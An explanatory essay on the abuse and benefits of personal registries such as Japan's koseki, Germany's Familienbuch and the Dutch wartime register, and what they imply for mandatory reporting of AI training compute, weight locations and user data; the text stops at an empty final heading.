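# Civil liberties objections to personal registries and what they imply for mandatory reporting of AI training and use

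## What is a comprehensive personal registry, and what would an AI registry record?

A personal registry is a compulsory record of named people that the state keeps up to date and many authorities use. Almost every country registers births, marriages and deaths. Japan's family register, the koseki, also records the parentage, adoptions and divorces of Japanese nationals. Germany had a similar register for married couples, the Familienbuch, until the end of 2008. Civil libertarians object that governments and criminals can abuse such registers, while defenders say they make reliable records easier to access. The same dispute now applies to laws that would require developers of artificial intelligence (AI) to report to a central authority how they train their models, where they keep them and what individual users do with them.

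A registry is comprehensive mostly because it links records about the same person. *Entwurf eines Gesetzes zur Reform des Personenstandsrechts* (Deutscher Bundestag, 2006), a German government reform bill, distinguishes registries that do this from those that don't. Some countries, including Great Britain, largely record each event separately, so a birth entry doesn't show whether the person later married. France, Belgium and the Netherlands add later events to the birth entry. Recording events separately appears to take less work, but an official who must certify that somebody is free to marry then has to search for other records. Linking also takes constant upkeep. Frohman (2015), a historian of population registration, argues that census snapshots could not give the modern state the continuous knowledge of individuals it wanted, and that a list of people is of little use unless the state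 can keep it current.

### How the koseki works

The modern koseki dates from 1872. Before the Second World War, a register covered a household head and his or her extended family. The present *Family Register Act* (1947), in the Japanese Law Translation version, limits each register to a husband and wife and any children with the same surname. Each person's entry gives their name, date of birth, parents, any adoptive parents, and the reason and date of entry. For anyone who came from another register, the entry also identifies that register, which links the separate family registers into one system.

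The municipality where the family has its *honseki*, or registered domicile, keeps the register. The honseki can be anywhere in Japan, and the family need not live there. In its slides *戸籍事務について* (2015), Japan's Justice Ministry describes koseki work as properly the state's job, which mayors do on its behalf. Families supply the information. Krogness (2014), in *Jus Koseki*, explains that parents must report a birth within 14 days, and that the clerk checks whether the form is filled in correctly but not whether the facts are true. A later amendment gave mayors an explicit power to question the people who file.

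For example, a woman born in 1960 enters the Sendai register created when her parents married in 1955. When she marries in 1985, the couple choose Yokohama as their honseki, so Yokohama opens a new register for them. Her entry there lists her parents and refers back to the Sendai register. The Sendai register refers back to the registers her parents left when they married, where her grandparents appear. When she dies, her heirs start in Yokohama and work backwards, asking each municipality for the registers it holds.

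Heirs will usually need several documents. In a leaflet for the bereaved, *亡くなった方の「生まれてから亡くなるまでの戸籍」が必要な方へ*, the city of Takayama tells them not to expect one register to cover a whole life, because marriages, changes in the law and computerisation have all led to new ones. It says a full set usually costs several thousand yen. Heirs can still get the older registers because municipalities keep closed registers for 150 years.

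Addresses are kept in a supplementary record, the *koseki no fuhyō*. If the woman in the example moves from Yokohama to Osaka, she registers her new address in Osaka. Osaka sends it to Yokohama, which adds it to the list of places she has lived since entering that register. Municipalities keep this record, too, for 150 years after closing it.

The registration she made in Osaka belongs to a different system, the resident register or *jūminhyō*. It certifies where a person lives and covers foreign residents as well as Japanese nationals. Public health insurance and pensions depend on it. The koseki certifies whose child, spouse or parent a person is. Since only nationals can be members of a koseki, it also serves as proof of nationality, and Krogness treats it as the country's ledger of citizens. The fuhyō links the two systems, so an official who has both a koseki and its fuhyō can see a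 person's relatives and past addresses.

For most of its history the koseki (family register) was compulsory and nationwide but not held centrally. According to the Ministry of Justice's *Overview of the Act Partially Amending the Family Register Act*, nearly all of Japan's 1,896 municipalities had computerised their registers, but no network linked them. Prompted by the 2011 earthquake, the ministry began holding duplicates of the registers in 2013, and it has since built a new system on them. Since 2024 people have been able to collect certificates at municipal offices other than the one at their honseki (registered domicile). The system is also designed to let a benefits office check whether one person is another's parent without a paper copy.

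Access has narrowed over the same period. Until 1976 anyone could inspect the registers, which helped people discriminate by descent. Today the people listed in a register can get copies, and so can their spouses, direct ancestors and direct descendants. Other private applicants must give a reason the Act recognises, such as the need to enforce a right. Public agencies can request a copy if a legal duty requires it, and lawyers and members of several other professions can request one for a client's case. Krogness points out that copies also list data on other members of the household, so a copy can still expose people other than the applicant.

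### How the Familienbuch worked, and why Germany gave it up

Germany arrived at the family register by linking records that had been separate. State registrars took over the recording of births, marriages and deaths throughout the Reich in 1876, and at first the entries were not linked to one another. According to *Die Quellen und ihre Inhalte*, by the registrars' association of Westphalia-Lippe (Fachverband der Standesbeamtinnen und Standesbeamten Westfalen-Lippe), finding out whether someone was still alive or had married could take a long and difficult search. Prussian registrars began adding cross-references between entries in 1926, and the rest of the country followed in 1935.

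Nazi Germany's Civil Status Act of 1937, in force from July 1938, introduced the first Familienbuch, which replaced the marriage register. Registrars opened a four-page sheet for each new marriage and kept it in a bound volume at the place of the wedding. One part certified the marriage. The other listed the couple's parents and children, including adopted children and children born outside marriage to female descendants. According to *Personenstandswesen und Personenstandsunterlagen in Brandenburg seit 1874*, from the Brandenburg state archive (Brandenburgisches Landeshauptarchiv), the part on relatives also recorded the spouses' Reich citizenship and their "racial" classification. The authorities suspended that part in 1944 to save work, and in 1945 Brandenburg's provincial administration set aside the racial provisions.

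West Germany introduced a new Familienbuch on 1 January 1958, which despite its name was an A4 card. The registrar had to create it by the day after the wedding. It held details of the couple, their parents and, later, their children. The marriage entry stayed where the couple had married and recorded the facts as of that day. When the family moved, the registrar posted the card to the registrar in the new town, who kept it up to date and could issue certificates from it. This was meant to let a family get its papers wherever it lived.

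In a 2006 Bundestag bill, the German government gave practical reasons for abolishing the Familienbuch, rather than the fear of abuse that the 1937 version might suggest. After almost fifty years, most people had never heard of it, and many confused it with the *Stammbuch der Familie*, a private folder of family certificates. Few asked for certificates from it, since offices and companies usually wanted a birth certificate from the original register. Every change of name or status in a birth entry also had to be entered on the card. About 400,000 weddings a year added to a stock of more than 20 million cards, many of which were in the post at any given time.

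Another complaint was about being excluded from the double record rather than being included in it. Unmarried couples and single parents saw the record as a privilege for married people and their children, and demanded equal treatment. The government expected abolition to save about €42 million a year once registrars had finished sending the cards back to the places of marriage, which would cost some €57 million a year for about five years.

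The reform law is dated 19 February 2007 and took effect on 1 January 2009, as the Deutscher Bundestag's *Entwurf eines Gesetzes zur Änderung personenstandsrechtlicher Vorschriften* (2012) confirms. The cards were kept. According to a leaflet from the town of Zwickau, *Die wichtigsten Veränderungen im Überblick*, a couple's card returns to the office where they married and becomes part of the marriage register there.

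Privacy did play some part in the wider reform. The government dropped people's occupations from the registers because data protection commissioners had asked it to. But the same bill widened the birth register to include a person's marriages, partnerships and children, to give a comprehensive overview of that person's civil status. The government described this as groundwork for future developments, after discussing a personal identification number that registrars might assign at birth. Germany gave up an expensive duplicate record and moved much of the linking to the birth entry, so it is a poor example of a country that gave up linked records for the sake of liberty.

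### The objection and the case for access

The simplest civil liberties objection is that information collected for a good reason can later be used for bad ones. The Gesellschaft für Freiheitsrechte, a German civil liberties litigation group, says that state collections of personal data carry "considerable risks of abuse, misuse, and security breaches". The objection applies even if the present government is a good one, because the registry will probably outlast that government and a thief needs to find only one security weakness to steal the data.

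The access argument is that people should not have to prove the same fact twice. Germany's federal government (the Bundesregierung) used it in *Making digital administration more effective* to defend a plan to link public registers through each person's tax number. An office that needs a birth certificate would, with the citizen's permission, get the information from the office that already has it, which would save the citizen a trip.

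Both arguments can be true of the same register. Chapman (2011), in *Geographies of Self and Other*, traces the koseki from its ancient forerunners to the present and argues that it has been an essential tool of social control, which rulers used to tax and conscript people and to mark some of them as outsiders. He also grants that a person has to be identified to be counted. Someone without an entry is harder for the state to find, but also has a harder time claiming an inheritance or a passport. The dispute is therefore mostly about which facts a particular register should hold and who should have access to them. The same questions apply to an AI registry, though it would record quite different facts.

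### What an AI registry would record

The AI model behind a chatbot is mostly a very long list of numbers called *weights*. Before training, these numbers are random and the model produces gibberish. In a *training run*, thousands of specialised chips pass text through the model, measure how far off its guess at the next word was, and adjust each weight slightly to reduce the error. They repeat this an enormous number of times, often for weeks or months.

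*Training compute* is the number of arithmetic operations this takes, counted in floating-point operations, or FLOP. For models that work on text there is a common rule of thumb:

training compute ≈ 6 × number of weights × number of tokens

A token is a word or a piece of one. For each weight and token, training takes about two operations to make the guess (a multiplication and an addition) and about four to work out the correction, which is where the six comes from. Training a model with 70 billion weights on 15 trillion tokens therefore takes around 6.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP. Because a developer can calculate this before the run begins, compute is a convenient basis for a reporting threshold, the level above which a developer must report, and some existing laws use it that way.

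Training leaves the developer with the model's weights. At two bytes per number, the weights of the model in the example take up 140 gigabytes, which fits on a portable drive. Anyone with a copy and enough hardware can run the model without asking the developer, so a government might want to know where the copies are.

*Deployment* means making the trained model available for use, either inside the company or to the public. For a public service, the company loads copies of the weights onto servers, often in several data centres. Users send messages to those servers, usually from an account, and the company can store the messages and the model's answers. Records tied to one user are *user-level data*. A report that a service has ten million users in Germany gives only a total and does not identify anyone.

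A law could require any of these kinds of information without the others:

| Kind of information | What the registry would record | About whom | How often it changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training compute | The developer, the model and the FLOP used | A company | Rarely: fixed once a run ends, unless the developer trains the model further |
| Location of weights | The sites and operators that hold copies | A company and its hosting firms | Whenever somebody makes, moves or deletes a copy |
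| User-level data | Identity, account activity or conversations | Individual users | With every session, or every message |

An AI registry would be a personal registry like the koseki only if it recorded user-level data. An entry on training compute would describe a company, but it is otherwise closer to the old German marriage entry, which recorded one event and then mostly stayed the same. The registry might still include some people's names, such as that of the employee who signs the report.

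A record of where a model's weights are stored would roughly correspond to the fuhyō, the koseki's list of addresses. But a person normally has one registered address at a time, while a popular model runs from many copies at once, so an accurate list would need updating every time the company added servers to meet demand. If a developer publishes the weights for anyone to download, nobody can keep a complete list.

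User-level data goes well beyond anything in either family register. The koseki records a person's legal status, which changes perhaps a few times in a lifetime, mostly through events that relatives and neighbours already know about. A log of chatbot conversations grows every time the person uses the service, and can include a question about a symptom they have not mentioned to anyone or a draft complaint about an employer.

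## How have officials and criminals abused personal registries?

Governments have done the gravest harm with personal records, mostly in wartime. Private detectives and their clients have done less serious harm over a much longer period, and the best-documented case involves Japan's family register. There is good historical evidence of both, although historians disagree about how much difference the records themselves made.

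### The Dutch population register under occupation

Before the Second World War, Dutch municipalities kept a card on every resident listing their address, family and religion. After the German invasion of 1940, J.L. Lentz, the civil servant who headed the Population Registration Office in The Hague, added an identity card that was very hard to forge. In January 1941 the occupiers also ordered Jews to register themselves. About 160,000 people did so, including some 25,000 refugees from Germany and Austria, according to Consider the Source New York, a history teaching site.

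The old cards made the order to register hard to evade. Someone who ignored it in January 1941 still had a card at the town hall, often with their religion on it, so an official could notice that they were missing. When the deportations began in July 1942, the authorities already knew where to send the call-up notices. About 73% of the Jews in the Netherlands died, compared with about 40% in Belgium and 25% in France.

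The Dutch resistance thought the register mattered enough to attack it. On 27 March 1943 a group led by the artist Willem Arondéus and the sculptor Gerrit van der Veen entered Amsterdam's registry dressed as policemen, sedated the guards and set fire to the card index. Most of the cards survived. The Germans caught many of the group and shot twelve people that July. Lentz's office in The Hague also held duplicates of the identity card records, which the police could use to detect forged cards. British aircraft bombed the building that housed them in April 1944.

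It is harder to say how much the register contributed to the Dutch death rate. The historian J.C.H. Blom emphasizes who ran the occupation. Hitler gave the Netherlands a civilian administration in which the SS and the Nazi Party were strong, while Belgium and France had military administrations. Four of the five leading officials in the Dutch administration were Austrian Nazis with an especially fierce hatred of Jews. EHRI's *General Introduction Part II*, a teaching text on the Holocaust in western Europe, notes that the occupiers left daily business to local civil servants in all three countries wherever they could, so obedient local officials can't fully explain the Dutch death rate either.

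Another reason for doubt is that Jews' chances of survival differed widely between Dutch municipalities, even though all of them kept the same kind of register. A register is also of little use once somebody has left their registered address. The occupiers paid bounty hunters to find people in hiding, and these hunters relied on informers and deception. Consider the Source New York estimates that one such group, the Henneicke Column, arrested 8,000 to 9,000 Jews between March and October 1943.

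Belgian municipalities also kept population registers, but theirs did not record religion. The comparison suggests that recording religion did more damage than keeping a register. Still, too much else differed between the two countries to work out how many deaths the Dutch cards caused. The safest conclusion is that the cards sped up the persecution and left people less time to hide.

### The 1940 US census and Japanese Americans

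The United States had no population register, but its 1940 census recorded people's race and address, and the census law of 1929 protected those answers. The historian Margo Anderson and the statistician William Seltzer spent years establishing what happened to that protection after Japan attacked Pearl Harbor.

Anderson and Seltzer show that section 1402 of the Second War Powers Act, which Congress passed in March 1942, set census confidentiality aside and let the commerce secretary hand over individual records. According to the Los Angeles Times (2007), they also found that the Census Bureau had helped lobby for the Act, which opened the data to other agencies "for use in connection with the conduct of war". The provision lapsed in 1947.

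The Census Bureau supplied two kinds of data. Scientific American's *The U.S. Census Bureau Gave Up Names of Japanese-Americans in WW II* describes one kind, block-by-block figures that showed officials which neighbourhoods in California and six other states had Japanese American residents. The figures were totals without names, but they showed the army where to look as it removed everyone of Japanese descent from the West Coast. History News Network's *In 1943, Census released Japanese Americans' individual data* records that the bureau apologised in 2000 for supplying these figures, after Anderson and Seltzer had published the finding.

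Proof that the bureau had also given out names took longer. An earlier article, *The Myth of Census Confidentiality*, accepted that the Act suspended confidentiality but found no evidence that identifiable information ever left the bureau. The bureau had no record of such a disclosure, so Anderson and Seltzer searched the papers of the Commerce Department's chief clerk, who handled requests from other departments. They found a request from the treasury secretary. In August 1943 the Secret Service, then part of the Treasury, had asked for a list of all Japanese Americans in Washington while it investigated reported threats to President Roosevelt. Anderson and Seltzer published the documents in 2007.

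Fordham University, where Seltzer worked, stresses that the bureau broke no law, because Congress had changed the law first. People who answered the 1940 census had relied on a promise that Congress withdrew less than two years later.

Census totals can harm a group even when they identify nobody. *The Myth of Census Confidentiality* argues that the law never stopped the government from using published totals this way, as long as no individual could be picked out. The issue came up again in 2004, when it emerged that the Census Bureau had given the Department of Homeland Security figures from the 2000 census on people of Arab ancestry, broken down by postal code.

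### What the koseki gave away

In Japan, the state did harm mostly by leaving family registers (koseki) open to the public. From 1898, anyone who paid a fee could inspect another family's register or get a copy. In 2006 notes to a reform draft, the Legislative Council (法制審議会), which advises the justice minister, explained that the public was given wide use of the registers because people often need to prove family relationships. Ninomiya (2005), *個人情報の保護と戸籍公開原則の検討*, a legal history of access to the koseki, finds that legislators did not discuss privacy at all when they debated the rule.

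In 1934 the mayor of Takasaki complained to the Justice Ministry that insurance agents and shop assistants were competing to read through the city's entire register. They wanted to sell conscription insurance, and gifts for births and children's festivals. Residents were annoyed, and the office staff could hardly do their work. The ministry replied that the office could not refuse them merely for having a commercial motive, so long as they did not obstruct the staff.

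Burakumin, the descendants of communities once treated as outcasts, had far more to lose. The government abolished outcast status in 1871, but many registrars went on writing "former *eta*" (the old word for an outcast) or "new commoner" beside their names. In 1924, after burakumin had organised a national protest movement, the ministry told clerks to leave those words out of copies. But copies still described other people as nobles, former samurai or commoners, so a blank in the status column marked the person as a burakumin. Ninomiya notes that the ministry did not have clerks leave the column blank for everyone until 1938. Even then, anyone who inspected the original could see the red line through the deleted word.

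Postwar registers had no such column, but investigators could follow the references in them back to older registers that did. The registered domicile was itself a clue. In *The Value of a Family*, Tsubuku and Brasor (1996) call it the only remaining criterion for treating somebody as a burakumin, and say that investigators could trace the original domicile even after a family had changed it.

An address can link someone to an outcast district only if the reader knows where those districts were, and in the 1970s sellers offered companies lists of them. The lists that came to light in 1975 probably came from a 1935 survey, according to Akuzawa (2019) in *「全国部落調査」復刻版出版差し止め裁判に対する意見書*, an expert opinion for a later court case. The survey named more than 5,300 districts and described their populations, occupations and standard of living. The body that conducted it was attached to the Home Ministry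 and was supposed to be reducing discrimination. An employer could check an applicant's registered domicile against the list in a minute or two. In a 2022 lecture, *公正採用の実現*, Okuda treats the scandal as proof of how deeply discrimination ran in Japanese companies.

In 2016, decades after the survey was compiled, a small publisher put it online and advertised a reprint on Amazon. The Buraku Liberation League and 248 individuals sued. On appeal, the Tokyo High Court ordered the publisher to delete the lists for most of the districts at issue and not to publish them in any form.

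The koseki also showed who had been born outside marriage. Tsubuku and Brasor explain that it listed a married couple's children as "first son" or "second daughter", and other children only as "male" or "female". If an unmarried mother gave up her child for adoption, a crossed-out box stayed in her register unless she moved her registered domicile. The stigma also made the records less reliable. In the 1970s a gynaecologist, Noboru Kikuta, falsified papers so that such children would appear to be the biological children of the women who adopted them.

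The koseki was so damaging because it traced descent over generations in a country where many employers and prospective in-laws cared about descent. Openness alone doesn't explain the damage, since England and Sweden, according to the Legislative Council's notes, also let almost anyone order a certificate of somebody else's birth or marriage without checking who is asking.

### Closing the registers

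From 1974, before the national government acted, cities and towns in western Japan refused to give copies of registers to people outside the family. Some of the people they turned away sued and won, because the law still entitled anyone to a copy, but the municipalities kept refusing.

National measures followed quickly. In February 1975 Japan's Labour Ministry told employers to stop routinely demanding koseki copies from new staff. If they needed one for a specific purpose, such as a wedding payment, they were to explain why, look at it and return it. That year officials also began covering the old status entries in the surviving registers. In 1976 parliament ended open inspection. Most outsiders who wanted a copy now had to give a reason, and a mayor could refuse if the purpose was clearly improper.

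Ninomiya thinks that the 1976 law achieved little. Municipalities issued more than 36 million copies in the 2003 financial year, more than before the reform. Applicants had to give a reason for their request, but someone checking up on a daughter's fiancé could give a false one, and the clerk had no way of telling. The law also exempted lawyers, judicial scriveners (who prepare court and property documents), administrative scriveners (who prepare official paperwork) and members of several other professions from giving a reason. Some investigators switched to the resident register, which also showed the registered domicile, until parliament restricted this in 1985.

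### Detectives, scriveners and forged forms

Detective agencies cannot request a stranger's koseki, so they have paid professionals who can. These professionals had their own request form, which clerks trusted. Ninomiya describes one administrative scrivener who sold copies to detectives for 2,500 to 3,000 yen each and advertised the service by fax. Another sold blank forms for about 60,000 yen per hundred. The professional bodies had numbered the forms since 1991 to trace misuse, but this only helped if somebody noticed it.

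The penalties were modest. A Japanese court ordered a scrivener to pay 15,000 yen for each of 79 false requests, or 1,185,000 yen in all. The scrivener had made the requests, mostly for address records, on behalf of four investigation firms over five months in 2004 and 2005. A list that the Internal Affairs Ministry compiled in 2006 shows that detectives were not the only customers. It includes scriveners who obtained records for financial institutions, a lawyer suspected of getting one for his wife, and a law-office clerk suspected of looking up a former partner.

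Cases like these led to the reform that took effect in May 2008. It introduced the current limits on outsiders' requests, made professionals state a reason too, and required all applicants to prove their identity. According to the city of Fukuyama, people who obtain a copy by deceit can be fined up to 300,000 yen.

The largest known fraud came after the reform. Its organisers ran a Tokyo office called Prime, which took orders from detective agencies across the country. The Nagoya District Court (2012) described the method in its judgment on one of them, a former lawyer. They took a genuine request form from a judicial scrivener who was part of the scheme and had an unsuspecting printer make copies with realistic serial numbers. They wrote an invented case on each copy, such as a client claiming a share of property, and posted the form to the municipality. A scrivener applying by post did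 not have to enclose proof of status if the professional body listed its members online, so clerks checked that the form was in order and sent the records.

The city of Osaka, in *戸籍謄本等の不正入手事件について*, puts the number of improperly obtained records nationwide at more than 10,000. Osaka received 217 of the requests and granted 206. Police made the first arrests in November 2011. According to the city of Kameoka, the victims in the first charges included a police officer in Aichi, and a court imposed a three-year prison sentence in May 2012. The former lawyer was sentenced to two years, suspended for four years. The Nagoya judge found that, beyond the damage of having their details on sale, the leaks had harmed some people enough to threaten their way of life.

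More arrests followed that September, this time of brokers who dealt in personal information. The Japan Federation of Gyoseishoshi Lawyers' Associations, the national body for administrative scriveners, said the cases pointed to a black market in such data, possibly linked to organised crime.

People can obtain records improperly without forging the forms. In 2021 police investigated an administrative scrivener in Tochigi who had used genuine ones. Osaka's account of the case cites a newspaper report that he had obtained about 3,500 records nationwide, but the authorities confirmed only nine as improper. Osaka had received 82 of his requests, and the one that a court found unlawful gave its purpose as exercising a right or fulfilling a duty. Most of the others may have been legitimate, or it may be that nobody could show otherwise, since a vague reason is hard to disprove years later.

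Criminals have entered false information in the koseki as well as obtaining information from it. A marriage or adoption takes effect when somebody files the form, so people have filed forged forms, for example to take a new surname and borrow money under it. Victims might learn of the supposed marriage or adoption only afterwards, and generally had to go to court to undo it. In 2003 the Justice Ministry told municipalities to check the identity of anyone handing in a form and to write to any party who was absent.

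### Which of these harms can a well-meaning government prevent?

Personal registries led to harm in these cases in four ways: corrupt or deceived insiders, theft by outsiders, new uses for old data (function creep), and a change of regime. A well-meaning government can do a lot about insiders, less about theft, and less still about function creep or a change of regime.

Insiders are the easiest abusers to manage because they leave traces. Japan's Justice Ministry has published a list of cases in which public employees misused the koseki. One Osaka employee was suspected of 130 improper searches in three months and had looked up the mayor's register eight times. The searches came to light only because the mayor asked in 2014 who had been viewing his records. Police arrested an employee of another city on suspicion of faking a land-survey request to get the register of a man he was accused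 of stalking.

After the first discovery, Osaka investigated all its koseki staff and found that 62 of about 980 people had used the registers outside their duties, mostly out of curiosity or to look up relatives. The city also checked the computer logs for a sample of days and found 336 searches by 36 people that were not part of their casework. Nine of the 36 had not admitted to such searches in the city's questionnaire, and were identified only when the city checked the logs.

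Another remedy is to tell people when a stranger gets a copy of their record. Ninomiya proposed this in 2005, with the person requesting the copy paying the postage. Many municipalities now have some version of it, but the city of Kitakyushu pointed out in July 2026 that national law does not require it and that a notice comes too late to prevent the disclosure. Kitakyushu notifies people only after someone has been shown to have obtained their records improperly. Telling people about every request would be a stronger deterrent, but it would also warn debtors that a creditor's lawyer was pursuing them.

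Clerks could also hand over less information. Someone proving their date of birth rarely needs to show their siblings' details. Computerised offices can certify a single entry, but Ninomiya found that single-entry certificates made up 0.04% of the certificates these offices issued in the 2003 financial year. If they were the norm, a forged request would reveal much less.

Theft by outsiders is harder to stop. In 2015 the US Office of Personnel Management disclosed that hackers had taken background-check files on 21.5 million people. Attacks have become more common since, and in October 2026 the number of breaches reported to Japan's privacy regulator jumped. Those reports are not specific to public registers, but registers face the same attackers. Good security lowers the risk of theft, and holding less data limits the loss when security fails.

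Well-meaning governments are often responsible for function creep, and each new use of the records tends to have a respectable reason. In March 2025 President Trump signed an executive order, *Stopping Waste, Fraud, and Abuse by Eliminating Information Silos*, which told federal agencies to share and consolidate unclassified records. The next month the US tax authority agreed to help immigration officials confirm the addresses of people with deportation orders. Catching fraud and enforcing court orders are ordinary government work, but these people had given their addresses to pay tax, and some of them will now hesitate to file.

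A government can pass a law that limits each record to a stated purpose, and Germany's constitutional court insisted on such limits in its 1983 census judgment. The protection lasts only as long as later legislatures keep the law. The US census lost this kind of protection in March 1942, with the Census Bureau's help.

Legal limits on a registry offer almost no protection against a new regime, because an occupier can simply ignore the privacy law. A government that sees the danger coming can try to destroy the records, but it has to act in time and find every copy, including any duplicates it made in case of fire. Never recording the dangerous fact is more reliable, and Belgium did not record religion. But it is hard to know in advance which facts will be dangerous. Dutch officials had recorded people's religion for decades before anyone used it to decide whom to deport.

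## What do registries make easier, and for whom?

People use a family register mainly to prove whose child or spouse they are, by showing a certificate from it to a passport office, a pension office or a bank. Japan's Justice Ministry counted about 42.6 million requests for certificates from the koseki (family register) in the year to March 2026, roughly one for every three of the 121.2 million people registered. A 2018 ministry paper describes a web survey in which people most often said they had needed a certificate to apply for a passport. The next most common reasons were reporting a marriage or other family event, claiming a pension or benefit, and settling an inheritance.

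Heavy use doesn't prove that the register helps people, because some office's rules made each request necessary. German offices usually asked for a birth certificate, so few people requested certificates from the Familienbuch. Japanese offices ask for the koseki, so people have to get it. A better test is what people would have to do without the register, and the koseki is hardest to replace in inheritance.

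### One inheritance, step by step

The Justice Ministry's April 2026 handbook for heirs uses a family of four as its example. The father, sole owner of a house and its land, dies and leaves a wife and two children. If they divide the property, worth 24 million yen, in the standard legal shares, the wife gets half (12 million yen) and each child gets a quarter (6 million yen).

To put the property in their names, they must prove to the land registry that Taro is dead and that they are his only heirs. They may also have to show that the Taro in the koseki is the Taro who owned the house. The land registry lists an owner's address, which the koseki lacks, but the koseki's address record, the fuhyō, can connect the two.

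Taro's latest register is enough to prove his death, but proving that nobody else can inherit is much harder. Suppose Taro had a daughter from an earlier marriage, who moved to her mother's register after the divorce. If he later transferred his registered domicile to another city, that city would have opened a new register, which would normally leave out the divorce. Someone who read only the new register might never learn that the daughter existed.

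The heirs therefore trace Taro's registers back from his death to his birth. If they find no other child, they have their proof. If they find the daughter, the three children share the 12 million yen equally, so Ichiro and Takako get 4 million each instead of 6 million. The linked registers protect the daughter's share even if nobody in the second family has heard of her. In a country that records births separately and doesn't link a parent's entry to a child's, Taro's own birth entry wouldn't lead the heirs to her.

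Some searches go back further. If someone dies without children and their parents are already dead, the spouse inherits three quarters and the siblings share the rest. The heirs then have to search the parents' registers too, to find all the parents' children. If a woman dies at 95 in 2026, her parents may have been born around 1900.

The ministry's regulations require closed registers to be kept for 150 years, counted from the year after they close, so one that closed in 1935 should be available until 2085. The ministry has said it chose this period partly so that families could trace relationships back to their grandparents' generation. Keeping old registers also helped detectives trace the ancestry of burakumin.

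Heirs can manage without a complete set of registers, however. Some old registers no longer exist, and the land registry used to ask instead for a municipal certificate that no copy was available and a statement by all the heirs that there were no other heirs. In March 2016 the Justice Ministry dropped the second requirement because heirs were finding it increasingly hard to meet. The land registry now accepts the certificate alone, despite some risk that the missing register named another child.

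Heirs also used to take the whole bundle of certificates to each bank and government office in turn. Since May 2017, they have been able to submit it once to a registry office with a chart of the heirs. The registrar checks the chart against the bundle and issues as many free certified copies of the chart as the family needs. According to the Legal Affairs Bureau, a family can use these copies at several institutions at the same time. A bank that accepts one can identify the heirs without reading decades of family records.

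### What changed in 2024

Until 2024 the heirs had to apply separately to every municipality where Taro had been registered. About 52% of people in the ministry's survey lived somewhere other than their registered domicile, so even a simple request often required a letter or a trip. When the ministry consulted the public on its reform in 2018, about a fifth of the comments asked for certificates to be available from any municipality, although the ministry had not raised the question.

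Since 1 March 2024 Ichiro has been able to request all his father's registers at the nearest municipal office. The service covers a person's own registers and those of their spouse, direct ancestors and direct descendants. According to the ministry's flyer, applicants must come in person with photo identification, and they can't get their siblings' registers or any that municipalities have not computerised. The sibling exclusion matters most in the hard cases, where siblings are the heirs.

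The service has also been slower than people might expect. The city of Sagamihara warns applicants that they may have to come back another day because, for now, it must check each request with the municipality that keeps the register. In May 2024, a connection fault between the national and municipal systems delayed certificates for about ten days.

Sagamihara can't issue single-person certificates through the new service. An applicant who only needs to prove their own date of birth must either take a certificate covering everyone in the register or apply to the home municipality for a single-person certificate. The easier route exposes more of the family's data, which is the opposite of what privacy reformers wanted.

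Government offices no longer need the paper in some cases. Someone claiming a benefit as a parent can write their own My Number (Japan's national identification number) and their child's on the form. The benefits office then checks over a government network whether the two are parent and child, without seeing the register. The Ministry of Justice compiles the answers from its duplicates of the registers. To reduce the risk of abuse, the offices exchange internal codes instead of My Numbers, the system logs who viewed what, and staff who leak information face criminal penalties.

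Passport offices receive a certificate rather than just a yes or no. Since 24 March 2025, people applying through the government's online portal have not needed a paper certificate, because the portal sends the passport office a code that unlocks an electronic one. This saves applicants a trip, but according to the ministry they can't view the electronic certificate's contents. Someone carrying a paper certificate to the passport office could read it first and notice a mistake.

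According to the ministry's statistics, requests for ordinary full certificates fell by 30%, from 40.0 million in the 2023 financial year to 27.9 million in 2025. But requests of all kinds fell by only 4%, from 44.6 million to 42.6 million. A remainder that the ministry does not break down rose from 1.3 million to 11.9 million, which offset most of the drop in full certificates. This remainder jumped in the first full year of the new service, so it probably consists largely of certificates from municipalities other than the home one. If so, the reform has saved people millions of letters and journeys, but they still have to prove their family ties almost as often as before.

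### Life without a koseki

A stronger argument for registers is that they protect the people they list. In March 2025 the Japanese authorities knew of 700 people without a koseki (family register). Japan's Internal Affairs Ministry says such people have difficulty voting, joining public health insurance, opening a bank account, getting a driving licence or passport, marrying and finding work. In 2020 an unregistered parent and child starved to death. According to the ministry, they had not asked the authorities for help because they had no koseki.

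Inheritance is also difficult for unregistered people. In a February 2026 leaflet, the Justice Ministry warns that they may struggle to prove that they are their parents' children. The koseki's thoroughness puts them at a disadvantage, since an official who is used to complete records has less reason to accept other evidence.

Many of these people are unregistered because of the family law that the register enforces. The law presumed that a child born within 300 days of a divorce was the former husband's, so registering the birth would normally have listed him as the father. A lecture in *NIBEN Frontier* (2024), a Tokyo bar association's magazine, explains that under the old Civil Code the mother was supposed to register the birth on time anyway and correct the father's name later. But only the former husband could bring the case to deny paternity, and many women wanted no further contact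 with him. The usual workaround was to leave the child unregistered and bring a case against the biological father, using a DNA test.

Since September 2014 the authorities have identified 5,133 unregistered people, of whom 4,433 now have a koseki. Officials still find several hundred new cases each year, and the figures exclude anyone they haven't found.

An unregistered person need not lose every service. In 2023 Japan's education ministry checked on 36 unregistered children of school age whose enrolment it had not yet confirmed. One had died before reaching school age. The other 35 were enrolled, and none had missed a period of schooling before enrolling, though one was often absent and one had stopped attending. The check covered only children the authorities already knew about, and a child in hiding is less likely to be in school. Still, schools can take a child without a koseki, and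 health insurers and banks could also accept unregistered people if their rules allowed other proof.

So registration partly protects people from the consequences of not being registered. That benefits someone living in Japan today, but it is a weaker argument for creating a register where none exists. A new register would also create a group of people missing from it.

### Which benefits need linked records?

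Most everyday uses of the koseki require very little of the information in it. A passport office has to know that the applicant is a Japanese national, and a benefits office has to know that one person is another's parent. Neither needs to know about the applicant's siblings or the grandparents' marriage.

National statistics require even less tracking of individuals. Municipalities fill in a slip for each reported birth, death, marriage or divorce and send it through local health offices and the prefecture to the health ministry. The ministry can then count last year's births without following anyone from birth to death.

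Marriage requires some linking of records, because the registrar has to find out whether either person is already married. Germany's 2006 reform bill shows that references between separate entries can provide this link without a family file. The bill also excused people from supplying facts that the registry office could look up itself. Because a person's birth entry would also point to their children, heirs could use it much as they would a koseki.

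Inheritance is the one common use that depends on following a person through life, and even then the heirs need only the series of registers that identifies the other heirs. Japan's foreign residents illustrate what can happen without such registers. They can't have a koseki, but they report births and deaths in Japan, and can marry there, on the same kinds of form. The municipality that accepts a form keeps it and can certify its contents. As of 2018, according to the Justice Ministry, municipalities generally kept marriage forms for 50 years but birth and death forms for only ten. A child of foreign residents could therefore lose this proof of parentage long before inheriting anything.

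During the consultation, somebody proposed letting foreign residents get these certificates from any municipality. The ministry advised against it because staff in every municipality would then need to be able to search the forms. The system stayed less convenient for foreign residents, but fewer officials could search the forms.

### Who keeps the register accurate?

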